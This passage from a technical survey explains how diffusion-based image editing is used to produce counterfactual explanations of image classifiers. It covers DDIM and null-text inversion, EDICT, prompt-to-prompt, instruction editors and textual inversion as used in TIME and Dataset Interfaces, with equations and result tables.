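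A weaker version of the objection is harder to answer. An unfamiliar picture may disrupt many of a classifier's features at once, so that its confidence falls after any strange edit, whatever the edit changed. The conclusion that the classifier depends on breed would then be too specific. Prabhu and colleagues have some evidence against this, because they also replaced the dogs with other breeds popular for pulling sleds, and the classifier's confidence in "dog sled" still dropped significantly. These pictures are not strange to a person, but they may still be unusual among ImageNet's photographs. Counting the breeds in the training pictures would show how unusual they are.

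Edits that make a picture more typical are a better way to separate the two explanations. Putting the hippopotamus in water made its photograph more like the training pictures of its class, and the label changed from wrong to right, which unfamiliarity can't explain. The corresponding test for the sled would be to add huskies to a snowy scene with no sled in it. If confidence in "dog sled" rose, the classifier would be treating the dogs as evidence for the sled. LANCE mostly reports falls in accuracy, which draws attention to the edits most open to the objection, although its measure of confidence also registers rises.

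Some evidence also suggests that edited pictures can predict how a classifier will perform under a distribution shift, meaning a difference between the training pictures and those it is later used on. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) generated chest X-rays and mammograms with altered attributes, such as scanner type or the patient's recorded sex, and compared classifiers' performance on them with performance on real data that differed in the same ways. The altered images predicted the direction and relative size of the changes in performance much better than simple changes of brightness or contrast did. The generator works from recorded attributes and a causal model instead of written edits, so the result does not carry over directly to LANCE.

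The objection therefore seems right about individual failures but wrong about the method. A single wrong answer on an odd picture is weak evidence of what a classifier has learned, but a fall in confidence that recurs across many pictures of a class, for ordinary variations as well as strange ones, is much stronger evidence. Prabhu and colleagues likewise warn that their single-image examples need further investigation before anyone concludes that a classifier has a systematic bias.

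### What words leave out

All these methods can test only what somebody has put into words. Prabhu and colleagues acknowledge that LANCE may miss abstract changes that are hard to express in language. A caption of a few dozen words leaves out most of a photograph, and captioning models learn from descriptions that people wrote for other people. Their captions tend to include dogs, snow and red jackets, but seldom the grain of a surface, the spacing of a repeated pattern or how a picture fades towards its edges. A classifier can use any of these.

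Textures illustrate the problem well because some of them have names. CounTEX's general library contains 1,197 concepts, including many words for patterns. To change a picture of a lion into a leopard, CounTEX gave its highest weights to "dotted", "polka-dotted" and "studded". These words suggest a leopard's spots, but the markings are actually broken rings with a darker centre. The library seems to have had no closer words. If the classifier distinguishes leopards from jaguars by the shape of the rings, "polka-dotted" would not capture that difference. An image editor that followed the word literally would paint a pattern the classifier had never learned, and if the label didn't flip, the coat pattern might wrongly seem irrelevant.

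Larger vocabularies help with concepts that have names but were left off the list. Kim and colleagues want libraries with finer concepts than single words and short phrases, and Kazimi and colleagues warn that a vision-language model's list may miss attributes that matter in specialised fields. Extending the list does not help with a pattern that has no name. Every candidate on the list may then fail to change the label, and the user cannot tell from the method whether the classifier is robust or depends on something the list could not express.

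## Inverting a real photograph and editing it through its prompt

Once a user or a language model has proposed a concept edit, such as turning huskies into schnauzers, the editor has to make it in a particular photograph. A text-to-image model can't do this directly, because it generates pictures from random noise and a caption, and a camera photograph wasn't generated from noise. Image inversion searches for noise from which the model would regenerate the photograph. The editor can then run the model again from that noise with a changed caption.

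Even with the right noise, changing the caption can change the whole picture. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, generated a picture of a lemon cake and then ran the model from the same noise with the caption "pumpkin cake". The new cake had a different shape, and the picture had a different composition. Adding "white" to a caption about a dog often changes the dog's shape too. The model uses the caption at every denoising step, and the early steps determine the layout, so a small difference in the first guesses can lead to a different scene.

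If changing the prompt also changes the photograph's layout, the edited image is useless as a counterfactual explanation, because anything that moved could have flipped the classifier's prediction. An editing method therefore has to recover the noise that generates the photograph and also preserve the layout when the prompt changes.

### Running the denoiser backwards

Adding random noise to a photograph is the crudest way to get a noisy version of it, and Hertz and colleagues found that this distorted the pictures significantly. Calculating the noise from the photograph is better, but the standard sampler makes this difficult because it adds new random noise at each step.

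Song, Meng and Ermon (2021), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, introduced a sampler, DDIM, that can run without the fresh noise. At each step it uses the network's guess to estimate the clean image, then mixes that estimate with the same guessed noise in the proportions for the next, less noisy step. The starting noise then uniquely determines the image, for a given caption and guidance weight. One step has the form

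$$x_{t-1}=a_t\,x_t+b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,C)$$

$$a_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}/\bar\alpha_t},\qquad b_t=\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}-a_t\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$$

where $x_t$ is the noisy image, or its compressed code in a model such as Stable Diffusion. Rearranging gives the step in the other direction:

$$x_t=\frac{x_{t-1}-b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,C)}{a_t}\approx\frac{x_{t-1}-b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_{t-1},t,C)}{a_t}$$

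Reversing a DDIM step exactly requires the network's noise prediction at $x_t$, but $x_t$ is unknown. DDIM inversion uses the prediction at $x_{t-1}$ instead, assuming the two predictions are nearly equal. It starts from the photograph and repeats this step until it reaches something close to pure noise.

The approximation works well without a caption. Song and colleagues reported that DDIM can "reconstruct observations with very low error", and *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024), which explains classifiers with a diffusion model, also describes the reconstruction as very accurate. The approximation works less well with classifier-free guidance. If the difference between the guesses with and without a caption changes by 0.02 between neighbouring steps, a guidance scale of 7.5, the usual setting for Stable Diffusion, turns that change into 0.15.

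Wallace, Gokul and Naik (2022), in *EDICT*, measured the effect on 5,000 captioned photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They inverted each photograph, regenerated it with the same caption and calculated the mean squared error, with pixel values running from −1 to 1:

| Reconstruction | 50 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder only, no noise | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
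| DDIM without a caption | 0.030 | 0.023 | 0.019 |
| DDIM with caption and guidance | 0.418 | 0.497 | 0.509 |

An error of 0.418 means a typical pixel is off by about a third of the full range, so the photograph is effectively lost. Without a caption, smaller steps make the approximation more accurate, as expected, but with guidance they increase the error. Wallace and colleagues traced this to the difference between the two guesses, which changes erratically from step to step when the image is very noisy.

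Lowering the guidance improves the reconstruction, but Hertz and colleagues found that it also limits how much the new caption can change the photograph.

### Null-text inversion

Mokady, Hertz and colleagues (2023), in *Null-text Inversion for Editing Real Images using Guided Diffusion Models*, found a way to have both. With the guidance scale $s=1+w$, the guided guess is

$$\tilde\epsilon=s\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,C)+(1-s)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)$$

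At $s=1$, the guess for the empty caption, $\varnothing$, drops out of the formula. At $s=7.5$, the formula multiplies that guess by −6.5, so the vector that represents the empty caption strongly affects the picture. Mokady and colleagues adjust this vector until the guided model reproduces the photograph, leaving the real caption and the network's weights unchanged.

The method first runs DDIM inversion with $s=1$ and stores every intermediate result, $x^*_0,\dots,x^*_T$. This path is only roughly right, but it gives the optimiser a target at each step. The method then starts from $x^*_T$ and denoises with $s=7.5$. At each step it searches for the empty-caption vector that brings the result closest to the stored path:

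$$\min_{\varnothing_t}\;\big\|x^*_{t-1}-x_{t-1}(\bar x_t,\varnothing_t,C)\big\|^2$$

Here $\bar x_t$ is the point the corrected path has reached, and $x_{t-1}(\cdot)$ is one guided DDIM step from there. The optimised vector is the starting value for the next step. Using a single vector for all steps reconstructed photographs much worse.

With 10 adjustments at each of 50 steps, the result was nearly as good as the autoencoder allows. Half as many adjustments already gave good results and took about a minute on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The user can store the vectors and reuse them for every edit to the same photograph, which is useful when searching through many candidate concepts.

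Adjusting the caption's own vector instead worked about as well for reconstructing photographs but made them harder to edit. Information about the whole picture ended up in one or a few words, so changing a word could change parts of the picture it doesn't describe. Editing still depends on what the caption mentions. Mokady and colleagues could reconstruct photographs even with captions taken at random from other pictures, but they could edit the print on a shirt only if the original caption mentioned it.

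In a test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each edit replaced the main object with another, and a classifier judged whether the new object was there. Null-text inversion with prompt-to-prompt succeeded in 61.1% of cases, compared with 51.3% for the next-best method. Using a classifier as the judge makes sense for comparing editors, but it assumes that the classifier is right. When the goal is to explain that classifier, the 39% of failures could come from either the editor or the classifier.

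The later *Negative-prompt Inversion* (2023) removes the optimisation by using the original caption's vector in place of the empty one. During reconstruction the two guesses are then identical, so the formula above reduces to $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,C)$ at any guidance scale. During an edit, guidance exaggerates the difference between the new caption and the old one, as it does in TIME. The published version (Miyake, 2025) reports visually equivalent reconstructions at more than 30 times the speed. However, it still relies on the approximate DDIM path, which null-text inversion also takes as its target.

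### EDICT

EDICT, the method that Wallace and colleagues proposed, removes the approximation. DDIM can't be undone exactly because the network's input at each step is the very quantity that the step changes. EDICT keeps two copies of the noisy image, $x$ and $y$, and updates each one using the network's guess for the other. A denoising step is

$$\hat x=a_t\,x_t+b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(y_t,t,C)$$
$$\hat y=a_t\,y_t+b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(\hat x,t,C)$$
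$$x_{t-1}=p\,\hat x+(1-p)\,\hat y$$
$$y_{t-1}=p\,\hat y+(1-p)\,x_{t-1}$$

The last two lines mix the copies slightly, because without mixing they drift apart and the pictures become distorted. To undo the step, one solves the equations in reverse order:

$$\hat y=\frac{y_{t-1}-(1-p)\,x_{t-1}}{p},\qquad \hat x=\frac{x_{t-1}-(1-p)\,\hat y}{p}$$
$$y_t=\frac{\hat y-b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(\hat x,t,C)}{a_t},\qquad x_t=\frac{\hat x-b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(y_t,t,C)}{a_t}$$

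The network's input is already known each time it runs, because $\hat x$ is available before $y_t$ is calculated, and $y_t$ before $x_t$. One prediction therefore never has to be substituted for another, however strong the guidance.

Wallace and colleagues usually set $p=0.93$. Suppose that at one position in the image the intermediate values are $\hat x=1.0$ and $\hat y=0.5$. Mixing gives

$$x_{t-1}=0.93\times1.0+0.07\times0.5=0.965$$
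$$y_{t-1}=0.93\times0.5+0.07\times0.965=0.53255$$

and the reverse calculation recovers both values:

$$\hat y=\frac{0.53255-0.07\times0.965}{0.93}=0.5,\qquad \hat x=\frac{0.965-0.07\times0.5}{0.93}=1.0$$

Mixing has multiplied the gap between the copies by $p^2$, or about 0.865, reducing it from 0.5 to 0.43245. Unmixing divides the gap by the same factor. Over 50 steps, the unmixing alone would magnify a rounding error in the gap about 1,400 times, or nearly 38,000 times with $p=0.9$. This is why EDICT uses double-precision numbers, and why $p$ can't be much lower. If $p$ is too close to 1, the mixing is too weak to keep the copies close.

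To edit a photograph, EDICT encodes it, sets both copies to the resulting code and runs the reverse equations with a caption of what the photograph shows, such as "a dog". It then runs the forward equations with the new caption, such as "a Chihuahua". When the caption stays the same, the reconstruction error on the COCO photographs is 0.015 with or without guidance, the same as the autoencoder's error alone.

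EDICT runs the network twice per step, so it takes about twice as long as DDIM. *Rex* (2025) considers EDICT generally unsuitable in practice because a later proof showed that it is a zero-order method, which means that taking smaller steps doesn't bring the whole path closer to the ideal one. EDICT can still return the original photograph. Wallace and colleagues also found that, at 50 steps, pictures generated with EDICT were nearly identical to those from DDIM.

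Exact reconstruction guarantees nothing about the edit, which is a more important limit for explanations. The equations return the original only if the caption stays the same. A new caption changes every noise prediction, and nothing in the equations ties the background to its old appearance. In practice, EDICT preserves much of the photograph. When Wallace and colleagues changed a dog's breed, even small lettering elsewhere in the image often remained legible. They also compared editors on photographs of five kinds of mammal, measuring similarity to the original and agreement with the new caption. EDICT beat DDIM inversion without a caption on both measures when the edit changed the setting or the style, but not when it changed the species, which is the edit most like a counterfactual between two classes.

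### Reusing the attention maps

Prompt-to-prompt, the method of Hertz and colleagues, preserves the layout more directly. It uses the cross-attention layers, where the caption influences the developing image. For every region $i$ of the image and every word $j$ of the caption, such a layer calculates a weight $M_{ij}$:

$$M=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

$Q$ comes from the image, $K$ comes from the words, and $d$ is the dimension of the vectors being compared. The layer then updates the image with $MV$, where $M$ controls where each word has its effect and $V$ controls what that effect is.

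To replace "bicycle" with "car", prompt-to-prompt runs the model twice from the same noise, once with each caption. At each step it copies the attention maps $M$ from the first run into the second but takes the values $V$ from the new caption. A region that gave "bicycle" a weight of 0.8 now gives "car" a weight of 0.8, so the car appears where the bicycle was. If the new caption adds words, the method copies only the maps of the words both captions share.

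Copying the maps at every step can preserve too much. In one of the examples, the picture captioned "car" was still a bicycle. Hertz and colleagues therefore reuse the maps only during the early, noisy steps, down to a chosen step $\tau$:

$$\hat M_t=\begin{cases}M_t & t\ge\tau\\ M^*_t & t<\tau\end{cases}$$

where $M_t$ comes from the original caption and $M^*_t$ from the new one. The early steps set the composition, and the later ones allow the car to take its own shape.

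The method can also multiply one word's map by a number between −2 and 2, for example to put more or less snow on a mountain. This could help test whether a classifier depends on snow, because a steady fall in its confidence as the snow increases is better evidence than a single flipped prediction.

Prompt-to-prompt is limited as a tool for explanations because its cross-attention maps are too coarse to isolate small objects precisely, and it can't move an object to another place. It was also designed for generated pictures, so when it edits a real photograph, any inversion error remains in the result. Hertz and colleagues corrected some of this error by using the maps as a mask and restoring the original background outside it.

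### Settings, and how they go wrong

The user has to decide how far towards pure noise to take the photograph, how strong to make the guidance and how long to reuse the attention maps. The best values depend on the photograph and the edit.

| Setting | Values used | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of steps inverted | 80% in EDICT's comparison of editors | No visible edit, especially if the shape has to change | The background drifts and the subject's identity changes |
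| Guidance scale | 3 for EDICT, 7.5 for null-text inversion | A faint edit or none | The background drifts and the subject's identity changes |
| Share of steps with reused maps | Varies with the edit | A new layout, with a different background or pose | No visible edit, as with the car that stayed a bicycle |

An invisible edit can make an important concept seem irrelevant. If the edit also changes the background or the person's identity, it can make the concept seem responsible for a flip it didn't cause. Strong guidance is tempting despite this risk because it also produces more flips, as it did in TIME's smile edits.

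Adjusting the settings for each photograph until the label flips is therefore risky, because it tends to select the versions with the most side effects. It would be better to choose the settings on other photographs and keep them fixed, but fixed settings will fail on some images. Wallace and colleagues warn that performance varies between inputs in ways that are hard to predict, and that some edits need careful wording. A reasonable compromise is to make several versions of each edit and have someone choose the best one without knowing how the classifier labelled them.

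### Editors that follow instructions

Many recent editors do not use inversion. The user supplies a photograph and an instruction such as "replace the car with a bus", and the model returns an edited picture. FLUX.1 Kontext and FLUX.2 from Black Forest Labs, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit and Google's Gemini image models (nicknamed Nano Banana) all work this way from the user's point of view.

In *FLUX.1 Kontext*, Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025) describe how one of them works. They further trained a text-to-image model on millions of examples, each with an original picture $y$, an instruction $c$ and the desired result $x$. An autoencoder turns both pictures into sequences of small vectors, and the model receives the original's sequence attached to that of the picture it is generating, with a position code to distinguish them. The model can therefore use the original at every step, and generation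 can start from random noise.

The training method is flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. It mixes the desired result with noise in a straight line, $z_t=(1-t)x+t\epsilon$, and trains the network to predict the direction from image to noise:

$$\big\|v_\theta(z_t,t,y,c)-(\epsilon-x)\big\|^2$$

To make an edit, the model starts at $t=1$, which is pure noise, and follows the predicted direction back to an image.

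This is much more convenient than inversion because nobody has to write a caption of the original, and a picture of about a million pixels takes 3 to 5 seconds. The autoencoder also loses less detail, so a classifier sensitive to fine texture is less likely to react to the encoding alone. Its average squared error on 4,096 ImageNet pictures was roughly a quarter of the original Stable Diffusion autoencoder's.

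An instruction editor preserves the rest of the picture only because it learned to do so from its training examples. Those examples can also shape its edits. Batifol and colleagues point out that editors trained on artificial before-and-after pairs inherit the weaknesses of the systems that produced the pairs. Inversion has an obvious control, which is to reconstruct the photograph with its caption unchanged, as LANCE did for its test set. An instruction editor has no built-in equivalent, although a user could ask it for an edit that shouldn't affect the classifier's prediction.

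They also show several failures of their own model. When asked to move a cup of coffee to the left, the model kept the cup in place and added milk foam. In another example, rewording the request slightly gave a woman a noticeably different face. Six edits in a row can also produce visible artefacts, which is a problem for methods such as *V-CECE* that keep editing until the label flips.

*Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 58 editing systems on a benchmark of 1,000 tasks and scored whether each result followed the instruction, preserved what it should and looked plausible. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, succeeded on 56.6% of the tasks. Closed models, including the Nano Banana series, generally did better than open ones, though open models such as Qwen-Image had substantially narrowed the gap.

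The figure of 56.6% probably understates how reliable these editors are for counterfactual explanations. The tasks require the editor to work out what to draw, such as how an object will look later or what follows from a rule. Recent models were already good at preserving appearance, and their main weakness was reasoning. An instruction like "Remove the car" needs little reasoning, and a language model can first make a vaguer request explicit. But human and AI judges assessed whether the edits preserved appearance, and a classifier may respond to changes that neither would notice.

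*Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) offers some evidence on whether the choice of editor affects the conclusion. Ding and colleagues edited the features that a vision-language model had cited as reasons for its answers, then scored from 0 to 1 whether its new answers and explanations reflected the change. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average was 0.674 with FLUX.1 Kontext Max as the editor and 0.657 with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Replacing the language model that wrote the edit instructions and judged the answers made a bigger difference, lowering the scores to 0.555 and 0.584. Ding and colleagues suggest that the choice of editor may matter little above a certain level of competence. That is plausible for averages, but two editors with the same average can still give different results on many individual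 pictures. The test also used only 120 image-question pairs and two editors.

Qwen-Image-Edit and the "dev" version of FLUX.1 Kontext have downloadable weights, so a researcher can keep a copy and repeat an experiment years later. The provider of a closed editor can change or withdraw it, perhaps without notice. Ding and colleagues recommend logging prompts, random seeds and the differences between images, but a seed is of little use once the model has changed. If a developer uses a closed editor to test one classifier in March and its replacement in September, a difference in the flip rate could come from a change in the editor.

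Saving every edited picture solves part of this problem, because anyone can then show the same pictures to both classifiers. But if someone later suspects that the editor also brightened the road when it removed cars, they will need new edits from the same model to find out. A closed editor also gives no access to the noise or the attention maps, so the user can't adjust the settings described above and can only reword the instruction and hope for a cleaner edit.

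## Learning the classifier's classes as new words

A classifier may depend on a feature that has no name, so a user cannot ask for a change to it in a prompt or an instruction. Textual inversion avoids this problem by using example pictures, instead of a definition, to teach a text-to-image model a new word. If the examples are pictures that a classifier labels "smiling", the new word should mean roughly "what this classifier labels as smiling", and an editor can use it in a prompt like any other word. It is hard to tell how much of the word's meaning comes from the classifier and how much from the example pictures.

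### Textual inversion

*An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) introduced textual inversion so that people could put their own objects, such as a particular toy or teapot, into generated pictures. A text-to-image model first splits a prompt into words or parts of words and looks up a vector for each one in a table. The rest of the text encoder turns these vectors into the code that guides the denoising. Textual inversion adds one row to the table for a made-up word, and training changes only the vector in that row.

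Training uses three to five pictures of the object and prompts such as "A photo of S", where S is the new word. At each step, the program adds noise to one of the pictures, runs the network to guess the noise, and adjusts the new word's vector $v$ to reduce the error:

$$v_*=\arg\min_{v}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\in D,\,\epsilon,\,t}\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,C(v))\big\|^2$$

Here $D$ is the set of example pictures, $x_t$ is the noisy version of picture $x$, and $C(v)$ is the encoded prompt with $v$ in the new word's place. This is the same loss that trained the generator, but now the network is fixed and only $v$ changes to fit the pictures. Gal and colleagues started $v$ from the vector of a rough description such as "cat" and trained for 5,000 steps, which took about two hours per object. The calculation needs gradients from the generator, so it doesn't work with an editor available only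 through a company's interface.

A learned vector can capture details that people leave out of descriptions. Gal and colleagues asked people to describe objects well enough for an artist to recreate them. Pictures generated from these descriptions missed details such as the colour pattern on a teapot, which a single learned vector reproduced. The vectors were less reliable for precise shapes. Two or three vectors reproduced an object about as well as one did but made it considerably harder to edit.

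The new word also picks up whatever the examples have in common. Gal and colleagues used this to learn a replacement for the word "doctor" from a small, diverse set of pictures, and the doctors generated with the new word varied more in gender and ethnicity. But if the examples share features that the classifier ignores, the new word picks up those too, which is a problem.

An earlier method, PALAVRA, learned words that only had to distinguish one object from others. Gal and colleagues point out that a word for a mug may only need to capture that it was black and white with text-like marks. That isn't enough to draw the mug, and pictures generated with PALAVRA's words were visibly corrupted. Textual inversion produces much better pictures because it learns the whole appearance of the examples. But a classifier only has to tell classes apart, so it may use much less of that appearance than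 the word captures.

### How TIME learns and uses its words

TIME (Jeanneret et al., WACV 2024) uses textual inversion to make counterfactual explanations. It uses Stable Diffusion 1.4 and learns two kinds of word.

The context word describes what all the pictures in a dataset have in common. For CelebA-HQ, a collection of 30,000 celebrity portraits, this includes showing a face. TIME learns the word from all the training pictures, without labels, using the prompt "A [context] picture".

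The class words come from the classifier. It labels every training picture, and for each class $i$ TIME keeps only the pictures that received that label:

$$D_i=\{x\in D : f(x)=i\}$$

TIME then learns a word for the class from $D_i$, using the prompt "A [context] image with a [class]". It does not use the dataset's own labels. Each word consists of three vectors, which Jeanneret and colleagues trained for 800 steps on batches of 64 images.

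To explain why a portrait got the label "not smiling", TIME inverts it with EDICT under the prompt for "not smiling" and denoises it under the prompt for "smiling". EDICT recovered the original portraits well, but Jeanneret and colleagues found that many of them were difficult to change. They therefore altered the guidance. Write $\epsilon(C)$ for the network's guess under prompt $C$. Ordinary guidance pushes the picture towards the target class, and TIME adds an equal push away from the source class:

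$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon(C_{\text{target}})+w\big[\epsilon(C_{\text{target}})-\epsilon(\varnothing)\big]-w\big[\epsilon(C_{\text{source}})-\epsilon(\varnothing)\big]$$

The two guesses for the empty caption cancel, which leaves

$$\tilde\epsilon=(1+w)\,\epsilon(C_{\text{target}})-w\,\epsilon(C_{\text{source}})$$

For example, suppose that at one position in the image the guess is 0.30 under the target prompt and 0.20 under the source prompt. With $w=4$, the result is $5\times0.30-4\times0.20=0.70$. Where the two guesses are equal, the weight makes no difference. The formula therefore exaggerates the differences between the two sets of pictures and leaves most of what they share unchanged. This partly makes up for each class word describing the whole appearance of its examples. During inversion, the two prompts swap places in the formula.

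TIME inverts the portrait for only $\tau$ of 50 steps to avoid large changes. If the label doesn't flip, it repeats the process with stronger settings. For smiles, the sequence of $(\tau,w)$ is (25, 3), (30, 4), (35, 4) and (35, 6). For age, the settings range from (30, 4) to (35, 6).

### Choosing the depth and the weight

Jeanneret and colleagues tested nine combinations of depth and weight on 1,000 portraits, without retries, using a smile classifier. Each cell gives the success rate, followed by the average face similarity between the original and the edit:

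| Depth | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 30.1%, 0.896 | 41.0%, 0.857 | 50.1%, 0.823 |
| 30 | 62.1%, 0.815 | 74.0%, 0.771 | 80.8%, 0.730 |
| 35 | 87.1%, 0.723 | 92.9%, 0.673 | 95.0%, 0.631 |

From the mildest setting to the strongest, success rises from 30.1% to 95.0% while face similarity falls from 0.90 to 0.63. The right choice depends on how much change a user will accept. Someone who wants a face similarity of at least 0.8 could use depth 25 with weight 5, which flips 50.1% of the labels, or depth 30 with weight 3, which flips 62.1%. The second setting is better because its success rate is 12 percentage points higher and its similarity is less than 0.01 lower. Likewise, depth 35 with weight 3 flips more labels than depth 30 with weight 5 at almost the same similarity.

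Jeanneret and colleagues advise raising the weight before the depth when an attempt fails. Their own figures suggest that raising the depth first works better for smiles, though extra depth takes more time.

The advantage of retrying over using one strong setting for every picture is that portraits that flip easily receive only a mild edit. With the full sequence of retries, TIME flipped 97.1% of smile labels on the test portraits, at an average similarity of 0.790. The strongest setting in the table did worse on both measures, although on a different set of portraits. The drawback, as usual when settings are adjusted until the label flips, is that the portraits hardest to flip receive the strongest edits. It is therefore worth checking which setting produced an explanation before relying on it.

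Jeanneret and colleagues also measured what each part of TIME contributes by removing one part at a time, at depth 35 and weight 4:

| Version | Success rate (%) | Face similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 92.9 | 0.673 |
| Generic description in place of the context word | 73.9 | 0.748 |
| Ordinary guidance, with no push away from the source class | 75.9 | 0.775 |
| One vector per word in place of three | 88.1 | 0.718 |

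Every part seems to help, but each one also lowers face similarity, so it's more informative to compare versions with similar success rates. The complete method at depth 30 and weight 4 has a success rate of 74.0% and a similarity of 0.771, almost the same as the version with ordinary guidance at depth 35. The push away from the source class therefore seems to make edits stronger but not more selective. In practice, it lets TIME use fewer steps, as Jeanneret and colleagues note. The evidence for the context word is slightly stronger. Without it, similarity was a little lower (0.748) at the same success rate, and some pictures contained artefacts.

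### Results on faces

The table compares TIME on CelebA-HQ with two gradient-based methods from the same research group, DiME and ACE, and with GCD, a later black-box method from *Global Counterfactual Directions*.

| Method | Smile: success (%) | Smile: FID | Smile: face similarity | Age: success (%) | Age: FID | Age: face similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.0 | 18.1 | 0.673 | 97.0 | 18.7 | 0.660 |
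| ACE (ℓ1) | 95.0 | 3.21 | 0.894 | 95.0 | 5.31 | 0.809 |
| TIME | 97.1 | 10.98 | 0.790 | 89.9 | 20.9 | 0.628 |
| GCD | 97.5 | 7.26 | 0.880 | 96.0 | 9.47 | 0.817 |

For smiles, TIME was competitive with the gradient-based methods of its time. It flipped as many labels as DiME, with better FID and face similarity. ACE had a better FID than TIME, but much of that lead comes from restoring the original pixels outside the changed region. Jeanneret and colleagues thought TIME's changes were easier to spot than ACE's, which were often blurred.

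Age was harder for TIME, which flipped 89.9% of the labels. About a fifth of its edited faces no longer matched the original person in a face-recognition test, compared with 5% for DiME and under 1% for ACE. TIME also changed an average of 4.2 facial attributes per portrait, as measured by an attribute-recognition network, compared with 2.1 for DiME and 1.5 for ACE. Some of these changes may belong together, as grey hair and wrinkles often do, but they make the explanation harder to interpret.

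Small differences in success rate mean little here, because the rate depends heavily on how strongly a method pushes the image toward the new label. In the ACE paper, Jeanneret and colleagues report that DiME flipped only 41% of the labels on CelebA-HQ at its default settings. They raised the rate to 97% by increasing one weight in DiME's objective.

TIME used 98 trillion operations per explanation, compared with 279 trillion for ACE and 1,004 trillion for DiME. Its advantage over both was larger in computation than in seconds. These figures exclude the hours TIME takes to learn its words, which matter less as the number of pictures to explain grows.

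These results are now mainly of historical interest. In 2024, GCD beat TIME on six of eight measures for both smiles and age. Its generator was about a sixth of the size of TIME's, but had been trained specifically on faces. *Global Counterfactual Directions* also reports results for TIME on CelebA, a larger collection of lower-resolution portraits. At its default settings and with words learned from 20,000 pictures, TIME flipped 89.9% of smile labels and 84.3% of age labels.

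The same paper objects that TIME assumes access to the classifier's training data, which a company may keep secret. The experiments did use that data, but the method doesn't seem to require those exact pictures. A user could collect similar pictures and have the classifier label them.

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) make a more serious criticism in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*. They argue that fast methods that find only one direction of change per classifier, among which they include TIME, often produce edits that are too weak to see clearly or that mix several changes together. In their example, a classifier detects blond hair in a dataset where blond people are more often women wearing heavy make-up, and the edit changes both hair colour and apparent gender. Their benchmark represented this family with a different method, so it didn't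 measure the fault in TIME directly. TIME's age edits do fit the criticism about mixed changes, since they changed four attributes.

### Why driving scenes were harder

On road scenes from BDD100K, TIME flipped 81.8% of the labels but altered much of each scene, as its low S³ of 0.765 shows. Jeanneret and colleagues concluded that such scenes need methods designed for them.

Using a single word per class probably explains much of the failure. A smile looks fairly similar and appears in roughly the same place from one portrait to the next. But the reason to stop may be a red light, a pedestrian or a car ahead, and one word has to cover them all. Position matters too, because a car is a reason to stop only if it is in the way. Gal and colleagues found that their learned words worked poorly for such relations. For example, the generator failed to place two learned objects side by side.

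Jeanneret and colleagues still considered the edits useful for finding faults. In one of their examples, the label changed from "stop" to "move forward" after the edit removed the red lights and added motion blur. Pictures taken from a moving car are blurrier than those taken from a stationary one, so the scenes labelled "move forward" probably contain more blur, and the class word would come to represent it whether or not the classifier used it. Removing the red lights might have been enough to change the label, but the edit made both changes at once, so the result doesn't show which one mattered.

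### Words learned from the dataset's labels

Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Interfaces*, used textual inversion to make test pictures that resemble a dataset except for one chosen change. They learned a new word for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes from the training pictures with that label. A prompt such as "A photo of a [dog] on the beach", with the learned word for "dog", then generates new pictures rather than editing existing photographs. The classifier is not used until the pictures are ready.

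The generator sometimes leaves out the object or the requested change, so a filter uses CLIP to compare each picture with two captions, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo on the beach". It discards any picture that matches either caption too poorly. About 80% of the pictures "in the grass" passed, but only 30% of those meant to show a person as well as the object. In a user study, people found both the right object and the right change more often in these pictures than in results from the Bing search engine. Pictures retrieved from LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned web images, had the right change about as often but the right object less often.

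When Vendrow and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for "a photo of a plate in the grass", using the ordinary word "plate", an ImageNet classifier recognised only 2% of the results as plates. With the learned word, its accuracy fell only from 90% to 75% when the plates were in grass. The results differed because plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, whereas those generated with the ordinary word were nearly always empty. When they used the learned word to generate empty plates, accuracy fell to 6%. They also photographed a real plate with and without food, on a table and in grass, to confirm that the missing food was the main problem.

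When the prompt used the ordinary word, a tendency of the image generator made the classifier appear to have a serious weakness to grass. Concept edits run the same risk whenever the prompt names a class. An image editor prompted to turn a bowl into a plate might produce an empty plate, and if the classifier's label didn't change to "plate", the missing food could be the reason. A learned word reduces this risk by making the generated plates more like those in the dataset.

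Vendrow and colleagues then tested a range of ImageNet classifiers on 23 changes of background, weather, lighting, style and other features. They measured how much each change lowered accuracy, and how far classifiers that did better on ordinary generated pictures also did better on the changed ones. Placing objects in water lowered accuracy about as much as showing them in studio lighting. However, the better classifiers did noticeably better on the water pictures but only slightly better on the studio lighting ones. Improved accuracy on ordinary pictures is therefore a poor guide to whether a classifier has become less sensitive to lighting.

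A class word from *Dataset Interfaces* contains no information about the classifier. It doesn't need any, because a person chooses the change, the word keeps the rest of the picture close to the dataset, and the classifier's predictions provide the evidence. TIME depends more on its words, because they determine what the edit changes.

### What a class word can contain

The classifier influences TIME's class words only through how it sorts the pictures into the sets $D_i$. If two classifiers use entirely different features but sort the pictures identically, TIME will learn the same words and make the same edits for both, apart from random variation in training.

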